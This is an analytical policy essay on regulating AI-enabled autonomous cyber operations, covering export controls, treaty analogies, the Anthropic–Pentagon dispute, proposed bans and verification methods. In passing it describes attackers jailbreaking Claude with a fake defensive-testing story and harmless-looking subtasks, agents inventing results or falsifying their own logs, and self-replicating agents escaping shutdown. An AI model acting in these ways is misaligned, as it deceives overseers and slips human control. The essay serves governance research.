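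Security researchers do much of this work every day. To report a serious flaw, a researcher may send the vendor an explanation of how to write code that defeats the program's protections, along with the code itself. If the vendor is abroad, sending that explanation could count as exporting controlled technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Because of the legal complications, Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can repair them.

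The United States dropped its draft and renegotiated with the other members. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also replaced the reference to operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower "command and control". The American rules took effect only in 2022.

The original control failed because it identified tools by a technical capability that attackers and defenders share. The amendment works better because it also depends on why people are exchanging the technology. A control based only on capability would cause a similar problem for AI, since any strong general-purpose model can write code that defeats a computer's protections. The Wassenaar wording mostly avoids this by covering only systems "specially designed or modified" for the purpose. It could therefore cover software that an agent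 uses to direct programs hidden in a victim's network, but probably not the underlying model.

In 2019 the members also added software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations to their separate munitions list, which shows that software can be treated like a weapon. But the arrangement is not a treaty, it generally does not control software in the public domain, and China, whose companies publish the best open-weight models, is not a member.

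### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar overlap between civilian and military uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but armies have also used it as a choking agent. Banning a list of dangerous chemicals would have hampered industry and missed any invented later, so the negotiators did not rely on a list alone.

Under its general-purpose criterion, the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical or precursor, unless it is intended for a purpose the convention does not prohibit and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. These purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The convention lists certain chemicals for inspection and reporting, but an unlisted chemical such as chlorine is still a chemical weapon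 if someone intends to use it for a prohibited purpose.

Under a similar rule for software, the power company's agent would be lawful and the cyber unit's copy would be a weapon, and no one would have to decide what the developer designed. The rule would also still apply if the model changed. It is the best answer to the argument that weapon rules cannot cover general-purpose technology, because states have already agreed to such a definition for chemicals.

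The Chemical Weapons Convention's approach would still be difficult to apply to AI models. The convention prohibits all use of chemical weapons, so its negotiators could list the acceptable purposes for chemicals and forbid the rest. A cyber attack on an enemy's radar may be lawful in wartime, so states would first have to agree which attacks to prohibit. Quantity is also much weaker evidence of purpose for a model than for a chemical. A water company that stores a hundred times more chlorine than it needs would look suspicious, but one copy of a model can serve for both testing and sabotage. Inspectors would have to infer an agent's purpose from what surrounds the model, such as stolen passwords, target lists and orders, which they would struggle to see.

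### Restrictions that providers impose

Companies that run models on their own servers can restrict them without an agreed definition of a weapon. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. This controls who can use a capability without requiring the provider to guess the purpose of each request. But it lets a company decide whose software gets early protection, and a small hospital supplier is less likely to be chosen than a large technology firm.

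Public models depend more on safeguards. Developers train them to refuse some requests and use filters to detect others. Filters have the same difficulty as the Wassenaar controls, because a request to find a flaw in code looks much the same whether it comes from the maintainer or a thief. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Stricter filters would stop more attackers, but they would also block more requests from maintainers.

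Usage policies limit by contract what a model may be used for. They can draw distinctions that no filter could, but a provider has to find out about a breach before it can respond. The best-known dispute over a private limit of this kind concerned Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

As of January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon had accepted these terms and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses.

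On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

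Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the separate designation under a 2018 supply-chain law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, partly because built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

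The September decision is the latest ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

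The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic's limit on autonomy applied to killing but not to hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the company as listing "cyber operations" among its models' existing uses. According to the court, Anthropic's policy permitted offensive cyber operations without requiring any particular level of human approval. Anthropic's limit therefore had roughly the same exemption for cyber operations as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, despite their broader disagreement.

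Anthropic's reason for refusing only partly fits this line. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Unreliability is a problem for autonomous hacking too, as Claude's invented results in the espionage campaign showed. The company also cited the grave consequences of a mistake in lethal warfare. A mistaken break-in usually does less harm than a mistaken missile strike, which is a fair reason to treat file theft differently, but a weak reason to do the same for an agent that can switch off a substation supplying a hospital. It is unclear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" would include such an agent.

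In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues mention reports that Anthropic had also sought assurances about some "offensive or lethal decision-making" without clear human oversight. If so, the two limits it finally defended did not include a separate one on unsupervised cyber operations. They consider those two limits quite minimal, noting that the limits might still allow AI to help select targets and to carry out mass surveillance of foreigners.

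There is also a serious objection to letting companies set such limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a supplier could impose a bad limit as easily as a good one. This is a good argument for putting the limits in law, but a weaker one for removing them while no law sets them.

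### Models that no provider can withdraw

Anthropic could not have enforced its military policy by technical means. The California court found that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no backdoor into the deployed models. The appeals court's concern about built-in restrictions is consistent with this finding, because a developer can shape a model before delivering it without controlling it afterwards. Anthropic still had a contract and could withhold its next model.

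The developer of an open-weight model has even less control over how it is used. The licence can prohibit attacks, but users can ignore it and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that military reuse of commercial models makes controls on the spread of AI infeasible. They were writing about intelligence and targeting, but a hacking agent is even easier to spread because it needs no missile or aircraft.

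Restricted access can still help defenders. Open models are some months behind in cybersecurity, so a programme like Glasswing gives defenders those months to repair flaws before open models can find them. The benefit depends on people installing the repairs, which owners of old industrial equipment may not do for years.

Rules that bind users apply whichever model they choose. A state that builds an agent on a downloaded Chinese model has the same duties under the law of armed conflict as one that rents Claude, and it cannot blame a provider for failing to stop it. Criminals will not submit their agents for legal review, so governments have to rely on better defences, prosecution and whatever safety testing developers do before they publish a model's weights.

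## Banning a capability or regulating its use

States can write two types of rule for AI-enabled cyber operations. A weapon-based rule prohibits or restricts a kind of object, such as a blinding laser. A conduct-based rule prohibits or restricts an act, such as attacking a hospital, regardless of the means used.

Two power cuts in Ukraine show how banning a capability differs from regulating its use. In December 2015, intruders took over computers at three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers by remote control while staff watched the cursors move on their screens. About 225,000 customers lost power, some for as long as six hours. A year later, a program that researchers named Industroyer blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. It contained the commands that substations use and sent them to the breakers automatically at a preset time. A ban on autonomous cyber weapons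 would have covered only the 2016 operation, even though the 2015 power cut lasted longer, while a rule against cutting off civilians' electricity would have covered both.

### The case for a ban

A ban is simpler to apply than a rule of conduct. An officer who finds a prohibited program knows she must not use it, and does not have to estimate how many homes share a power line with the target. Engineers can refuse to build it, and allies can refuse to join an operation that relies on it. A ban may also create a stigma that affects governments outside the treaty. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, but it hardly used such mines in Afghanistan and Iraq, perhaps partly because of that stigma.

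The history of weapons treaties suggests that bans work best when they come early. According to the ICRC, the most successful humanitarian disarmament treaties prohibited a weapon before armies had fielded it. It cites the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Once armed forces depend on a weapon, each is reluctant to give it up before its rivals do.

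Landmines are an example of states acting late. The CCW restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. Under the 1996 rules, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must self-destruct within 30 days. Most states decided that this still left civilians in too much danger and agreed to a full ban a year later. That ban has weakened since 2025, because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty for fear of a Russian attack.

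The laser protocol is the more encouraging example, but armed forces gave up little by accepting it. It prohibits only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. A ban on destructive worms would come late, because states have used them since at least Stuxnet. States may still have time to act on language-model agents, since there is no public record of one causing damage in a war. But armed forces expect much more from hacking agents than they did from blinding lasers, so a ban would have to be as narrow as the laser protocol to have a similar chance of success.

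One argument for a ban applies specifically to software. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that an out-of-control drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, which makes it more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. An autonomous cyber agent could copy itself to other computers, divide its model among many machines and replace any copies that defenders delete. They concede that a large model split up this way would run slowly, and that there was no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent. If such an agent is possible, though, a rule that applies to each attack separately would come too late, because the decision to release the agent matters most.

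### Boundaries, copying and defence

Despite this danger, Dubber and Lazar oppose a ban. Cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, and they give small states unusual leverage. And if a state showed inspectors which flaws its tools exploit, the owners of the vulnerable systems would fix those flaws, making the tools useless.

Dubber and Lazar's other main argument is that code spreads in a way that uranium does not. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and about ten weeks later NotPetya used one of them. They expect that rogue states and criminals would ignore a ban, and that defenders would become complacent. They would rather have states keep such agents away from proxy groups, pay for research on detecting and disabling them, and make sure people can run power and water systems by hand.

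Deniability is the most serious of these objections, because a government could keep a prohibited program with little risk of anyone finding it. The others are weaker. The leak of the NSA's tools is also an argument for limiting what states build, since nobody can steal tools that were never built. Criminals would ignore a ban, but armed forces have more money and more reason to prepare attacks on power grids, and many of them do follow treaties. The fear of complacency is speculative, and soldiers still train with gas masks even though a treaty bans chemical weapons.

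A broad ban would also be hard to define, because attackers and defenders use the same agents. Even if states defined the ban by purpose, they would first have to agree on which attacks to prohibit. A ban on the capability itself would mostly take tools away from defenders, who tend to obey the law.

Supporters of a ban can reply that it need not cover every autonomous cyber capability. Defenders need agents that can find and exploit flaws, but they have little use for a program that spreads without permission and that nobody can stop. In 2003, the Welchia worm spread without permission to remove another worm and install Microsoft's patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to help. A general ban therefore looks like a mistake, but the defensive value of some autonomous capabilities does not rule out a narrow ban on self-spreading programs that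 nobody can stop.

### Conduct rules in wartime

In an armed conflict, the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to a cyber attack as they do to a bombing. IHL also gives special protection to hospitals, drinking-water installations and, with some exceptions, dams and nuclear power stations. It requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that do not amount to an attack. So a state that defines "attack" narrowly, as Israel does, still has to consider the civilians who depend on a network it disables.

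According to the ICRC, IHL also contains a general rule prohibiting weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A worm built like NotPetya would probably break this rule, provided that code can be a weapon. States would not need a new treaty to condemn its use in war, although a treaty would remove the doubt about whether code counts as a weapon.

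Outside armed conflict, a cyber operation that causes effects in another country may be an unlawful use of force, an illegal intervention or a violation of sovereignty. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* concludes that legality generally depends on the nature and extent of the effects, and that autonomous operations raise the same kinds of legal issues as other cyber operations. Autonomy makes a violation more likely because the effects are harder to predict. States disagree about how serious an effect must be to break these rules.

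### The eleven norms of 2015

The UN norms partly fill this gap in peacetime. In 2015 a group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, recommended eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. Eight of them describe things that states should do:

- cooperate to make the use of information technology more secure
- consider all the relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attributing it
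- help each other to pursue criminal and terrorist uses
- respect human rights online
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- respond to requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack
- protect supply chains and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools
- encourage people to report vulnerabilities

The other three call for restraint. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, and should not harm other countries' computer emergency response teams. They should also not conduct or knowingly support operations that breach their obligations under international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or otherwise impair its service to the public.

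The norm on critical infrastructure covers only operations that already violate international law, so it does not protect a power station that has become a lawful target in a war. Each state also decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. The word "intentionally" is another problem when agents are used. If an agent shuts down a substation on its way to a radar and a hospital loses power, the commander can say that nobody intended to cut off the hospital. The phrase "otherwise impairs" may cover this case, but a state could read "intentionally" as applying to that phrase too.

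Compliance with the UN cyber norms has been poor in the most serious cases. In December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. That same month, a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine for the first time. In 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a hacking operation that included the Ukrainian power cuts and the NotPetya attack. Russia, whose expert had agreed to the norms, denies responsibility.

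*The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* (Wired-Gov, 2025) reviews the norms on their tenth anniversary and describes persistent state-linked operations, increasingly against critical infrastructure. In its example, Chinese state-linked hackers and others used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter hundreds of organisations. Much of this activity may not breach the norm, because an intruder who only copies files from a power company has not damaged or impaired anything.

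The norms may have had some effect. Attacks that shut down civilian services remain rare outside armed conflict, although states have the skill to carry them out. Fear of retaliation could explain this restraint just as well, and nobody can observe the operations that a government considered and rejected. The norms have at least given victims an agreed standard to cite when they complain.

### What conduct rules leave open

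The main advantage of conduct rules is that they still apply when technology changes. The UN experts who wrote the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure had never seen a language-model agent, but the norm applies whether an operation is carried out by such an agent or by a person typing commands. Applying it does not require deciding whether a program is a weapon or how autonomous it is.

Most conduct rules apply only once a state has decided to act. A government can build an agent, place it in a rival's power grid and leave it there for years without breaching the norm on critical infrastructure, at least while the grid keeps working. In wartime the rule on precautions applies earlier, since it covers planning, and many states have to review new weapons before using them. States have no similar duty in peacetime, when they do most of their preparation.

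Conduct rules also depend on identifying who acted. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, expect autonomous agents to make this harder, because an agent may choose targets or escalate an operation beyond its instructions, and may leave misleading evidence. They add that states remain legally responsible for the operations they deploy. This difficulty does not favour a ban, because a blackout gives investigators evidence to examine, while a prohibited program stored on a government server does not.

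The most important gap in the eleven norms is that they address the results of an operation, not whether a human made the decisions. A state could respect all of them while using an agent that chose targets and acted against them on its own, as long as it did no unlawful damage. IHL addresses this gap better because the ICRC and many states read its rules on attack as presupposing human judgement, while the norms contain no comparable wording.

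Present rules of conduct do not address autonomy, but such rules could. Automatic "hack-back" software, for example, responds to an intrusion by disrupting the attacker's computers. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, such software could act lawfully only if it could make complex legal and factual assessments, and a mistake could escalate a conflict. A rule of conduct requiring a person to make those assessments would solve the problem.

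### Four designs between a ban and a rule of conduct

Several designs combine the two approaches. The table shows how four of them apply to two worms and to a goal-directed agent like the one in the radar example.

| Design | NotPetya | Stuxnet | Goal-directed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on self-spreading tools that nobody can recall | Prohibited | Prohibited, unless a distant end date is enough | Not covered unless it copies itself |
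| Human authorisation before effects on critical infrastructure | Fails: nobody could have named the victims | Passes if a person may approve a target description in advance | Passes if a person approves each effect |
| Ban on autonomous intrusion into nuclear command systems | Covered only if accidental spread counts | Not covered | Prohibited, but the agent may not recognise the system |
| Two tiers: prohibit some systems, restrict the rest | Prohibited | Restricted | Depends on the meaning of "unpredictable" |

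A ban on self-spreading tools has a good precedent in a 1907 convention on sea mines. It required floating contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control, and anchored ones to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. A modern version could require any self-spreading program to shut down within a fixed time of losing contact with its operator, or when it leaves a set of permitted networks. The version of Stuxnet released in June 2009 was set to stop spreading after a date in June 2012, a much longer limit than the hour allowed for floating mines.

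This rule would apply whether or not the program uses AI or counts as a weapon. It would cover the self-copying agents that worry Dubber and Lazar, and states could agree to it before anyone deploys one. Its main weakness is that it would not cover an agent that works from a single server, as most known agents have. States might also not comply with it. In both world wars, navies laid mines with little regard for the 1907 rules, which are the precedent for this one.

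The requirement that a person approve any effect on critical infrastructure suits agents better. In the radar operation, a commander would have to approve opening the breaker before the agent did so. Csernatoni and Pawlak propose political approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk deployments, but approving a deployment does not mean approving each effect. A minister who authorises an agent in March has made no judgement about the breaker it selects in June. It would be sensible to require both approvals, with the minister approving the operation and an officer approving each effect.

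An agent may also damage infrastructure without recognising it, for example by attacking a commercial data centre that runs the software for a town's water pumps. A safer version would require approval for any effect on systems that a person has not already identified as military. For a worm, the main question is how specific the approval has to be. If a general description of the target is enough, Stuxnet would comply, and so might programs with much looser descriptions.

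Nuclear command systems are the networks that leaders use to receive warnings and send launch orders. A state that finds an intruder there cannot tell whether the intruder is listening or preparing to disable the network, and in a crisis it might fear losing its ability to retaliate. A human hacker would cause the same alarm, so in principle a ban on intrusions should cover people too. The reason to limit it to autonomous software is practical, because states are unlikely to give up spying on each other's nuclear forces but may accept that a person must make the decision to risk an intrusion.

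A ban on sending autonomous agents into nuclear command systems would be hard to comply with because the same satellites and cables often carry both nuclear and ordinary military messages, and states keep the details secret. An agent sent to disrupt air defences could enter a nuclear network by accident, as could a worm like NotPetya. To comply, an armed force would have to keep autonomous agents away from many of the military networks where it would most like to use them. Still, the ban would be narrower than almost any other, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and neither companies nor network defenders have a legitimate reason to send an agent into another country's nuclear command system.

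Many states at the Geneva talks favour a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC's version would prohibit those that target people and those whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ban on targeting people would seldom matter in cyber operations, though it would rule out an agent that searched for soldiers' pacemakers to disable them.

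The ICRC's test for unpredictability is better read as applying to a weapon's effects than to each step it takes, because the effects are what harm civilians. The ICRC's reason for the prohibition is that users must be able to foresee those effects with reasonable certainty. Nobody can predict each step a language-model agent will take, but an agent might still meet that standard if separate software prevents it from switching anything except one breaker. A strict reading would put all language-model agents in the prohibited tier, since the ICRC gives weapons that incorporate machine learning as a likely example of unpredictable weapons.

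The restrictions in the other tier would need changes to work for software. The ICRC wants to allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This condition is demanding but possible to meet at sea. Armed forces send much of their data over civilian cables and servers, so the condition would allow autonomous software in few places other than closed military networks. States could instead require human approval wherever civilians depend on the target.

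A ban on self-spreading tools would work well alongside a requirement of human authorisation, because the ban covers programs that nobody can supervise after release and the requirement covers agents that a person can still supervise. Neither would prevent a company from using an agent to test its own network.

### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

Most recent proposals come from researchers and campaigners, and no government appears to have adopted any of them for cyber operations. In a July 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Csernatoni and Pawlak urge the European Union to press for international constraints on autonomous cyber weapons, modelled on those under discussion for lethal autonomous weapons. They want red lines around civilian critical infrastructure, hospitals and nuclear command systems, and warn that the EU would need a credible deterrent for this to work. The EU funded the paper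 through a cyber diplomacy project, but the paper does not represent the EU's position.

In *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS argued that autonomous agents could escape their operators' control and become impossible to shut down. Their recommendations, summarised in IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*, include new international norms alongside technical defences. This is closer to the 2015 approach than to a weapons treaty.

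A wider appeal asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* reports that the appeal's possible prohibitions include malicious cyber use, AI systems that replicate without explicit human authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. Together, the last two would prohibit much the same things as a ban on self-spreading tools, and they would apply in peacetime. Governments had made no such agreement by early December.

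The United States is moving in the other direction. The Trump administration's March 2026 cyber strategy promotes AI agents for both network defence and disruption, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. Just Security describes this as a shift from treating AI as a security tool to treating autonomous agents as instruments of both attack and defence. A government with that policy is unlikely to support a broad ban, though it could accept a narrow one that allowed most of its agents.

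The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have come closest to supporting human authorisation. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is unclear whether switching off a city's power through a network would count as such a decision. Two months earlier the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The channel could help if one side's agent entered the other's nuclear network by mistake, but it does not prohibit the intrusion.

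A government could propose one of these designs at the UN through the Global Mechanism, the permanent cyber body in New York. The body has a thematic group on emerging threats and technological developments, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The easiest proposal would be guidance on the existing norm about critical infrastructure, recommending that a person approve any effect before software causes it. The guidance would not be legally binding, but states could adopt it without agreeing on what a cyber weapon is.

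## Verifying limits on autonomous cyber capabilities

A government that accepts a limit on autonomous cyber operations will want to know whether its rivals are complying. Verification means checking this through inspections, sensors, records or intelligence. The facts to be checked depend on the rule. Under a ban on self-spreading tools, the verifier needs to know whether a state possesses or has released one. If a person must approve each effect, the verifier has to establish how much the software did without human approval.

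### Possession, autonomy and use

*Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) lists what arms inspectors have traditionally checked: where weapons are, how many there are, whether some measurable property stays below a threshold, and who trades in them. Counting does not work for software, because anyone can copy it. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can copy in about 13 minutes. An inspector who watches a technician delete one copy learns nothing about any others. Users can also hide software in encrypted areas that look like free disk space.

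Finding an attack tool proves little, because companies use the same tools to test their own networks. Inspection could also destroy the tool's value by exposing the flaw it exploits, as Dubber and Lazar warned. A RAND study that Reinhold and Reuter cite found that exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker last 6.9 years on average, so a state that admitted inspectors could lose years of use from an exploit.

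The degree of autonomy is even harder to establish, because a human approval step may be only a setting. An inspector might see an agent wait for human approval before it opens a circuit breaker, but after she leaves, an operator can remove that step by changing one line in a configuration file. Even if she stayed permanently, she could not tell whether other copies of the agent were running without it.

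Using a cyber capability leaves more evidence, but the victim sees only the commands, not the people behind them. If investigators find that an intruder sent twelve commands a second to sixty machines, they can be confident that software issued them. But the commands would look the same whether or not a commander had approved the operation an hour earlier.

The table shows how far five proposed methods could answer each question.

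| Method | Does the state possess the tool? | How much does the software decide? | Has the state used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Only if the state admits it | Stated policy only | Only if the state admits it |
| Confidential inspection | Declared copies only | Only for the version on show | No |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Large facilities only | No | Perhaps, for very large operations |
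| Tamper-evident records | No | Yes, for recorded operations | Yes, for recorded operations |
| Investigation after an incident | Sometimes, from recovered code | Often for a worm, seldom for a remote agent | Yes, if the victim notices |

### Declarations and confidential inspection

States could declare which units conduct cyber operations, whose approval those units need, and what the state has promised not to do. The Pentagon already publishes some of this in its directive and its testing instruction. Exchanging such documents would let each side ask questions and notice contradictions, for example between a declared approval rule and a training manual, but it would not expose a careful lie. States may also not take part. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed in the 1980s to exchange yearly declarations, but in most years since, fewer than half have filed one.

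The US–China incident channel and its accompanying dialogue belong in this category. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She points out that they are not arms control because they have no verification or enforcement. An officer who believes the other side's stated policy of requiring a commander's approval may be slower to interpret a stray intrusion as an attack.

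Inspectors would learn more from the software itself, and cryptography could let them check it without reading the code. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A state could deposit the hash of an approved agent with an inspectorate, which could later use it to confirm that the agent on a given server was the approved one.

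*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a newer way to check which model produced an output. The operator commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals a few randomly chosen entries. This takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for earlier methods. An inspector could use it to confirm that a declared model wrote a particular command. But the human approval step is usually in the software around the model, which this method doesn't check. It also doesn't reveal a second agent on an undeclared machine.

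Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the radiation coming through the closed launch canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to argue that AI lacks comparable physical measurements. No such physical signal distinguishes a program that waits for approval from one that does not.

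Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. That is plausible for a commercial data centre, but a state would be especially reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to a cyber unit's offices. Vignard found it hard to imagine states or companies opening their code at all. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, acknowledged that even well-documented software is hard to interpret and that its owner may obscure it deliberately. The experts interviewed for a study reported in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* saw no chance for verification, mainly because it would be so intrusive. The researcher Helene Pleil concluded that states should ban certain actions rather than tools.

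### Chips and data centres

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements is about large computing facilities, because developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could start on the last three with little preparation, but that the technical layers need substantial research before they could stop a determined cheat.

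Their proposals cover activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They concede that a leading model may be dangerous at a smaller scale, and that whistleblowers are less likely to expose a small deployment because it needs few people.

A hacking agent can run on far less. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them can hold the trillion-parameter model described above. Two ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough to run it and would draw roughly 16 kilowatts, about as much as six or seven electric kettles.

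*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden data centre can be before inspectors can no longer find it. Inspectors can reliably use satellites to find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is unusually large. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning. One proposal the paper reviews would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. That threshold is the size of the two servers in this example, and more than 600 times smaller than what inspectors can reliably find by satellite.

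By one estimate, about a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have no traceable owner. That is enough to run some 60,000 copies of the agent, at 16 chips per copy. The 10,000-chip detection limit comes from a single study of public satellite images. Intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller clusters, but finding one agent would require detecting clusters hundreds of times smaller.

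Monitoring could still support some rules, because it might reveal that a state was training a new model on a large scale or running many thousands of agents at once. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), data-centre inspections are feasible today, but they are labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes between a cluster and the outside world. These records could later help show whether the cluster's owner had declared its work honestly. The proposal does not cover undeclared computers, where a government would run an agent it wanted to hide.

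Reinhold and Reuter suggest simpler measurements for military facilities, such as electricity use, cooling, network capacity and the number of technicians. In 2013 the security company Mandiant used expanded network capacity, among other evidence, to link a series of intrusions to a Chinese army unit. Such measurements can show that a cyber force is growing, but not what its software does. Limits based on them also go out of date, because a facility with a fixed power supply can do more computing every few years.

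### Records of who approved an operation

If nobody can confirm beforehand that a weapon needs human approval, inspectors can ask afterwards for proof that a human gave it. Mark Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed this for armed drones in 2013. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) describes a version in which the drone's owner records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and commander. The owner keeps these records and gives a treaty organisation only their hashes and the times. Some months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the original records of certain attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. If anyone has altered a record, its hash will not match the one the organisation holds.

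The method suits an agent that works from its operator's own server. In the radar operation, the commander's side would record her approval and deposit the hash before the agent opened the breaker, so that she could not invent the approval later. The record would have to be kept on a machine the agent could not reach, since agents have planted false results in their own logs. Reinhold and Reuter describe audit logs in which each entry depends cryptographically on the ones before it, so that changing one invalidates everything after it.

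Secrecy is a bigger problem for cyber operations than for drones. Altmann expects a delay of months, and probably not much more than a year, before the owner hands over the originals. By then, a video of a drone strike reveals little, but an exploit may remain usable for years. States could reduce this problem by hashing the approval separately from the technical details and disclosing only the approval. They would still have to admit to the operation, and many would refuse.

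These records also cannot reveal an operation that nobody recorded. A drone strike is hard to conceal, so a strike without a record would be suspicious, but a state that disables a factory through rented servers can deny involvement and deposit no record. Even a genuine record proves only that someone approved the action, not that they understood it. The method would therefore probably be more useful inside a government than between rivals, because a defence ministry's lawyers or a parliamentary committee can demand every record and do not depend on an adversary's honesty.

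### Investigation after an incident

After an attack, victims can recover malicious code, trace servers and compare the attacker's methods with those in earlier cases. Copies of a worm such as Stuxnet show how much of the decision-making was automated. With a remotely run agent, however, investigators may identify the attacker without learning whether a person approved the attack.

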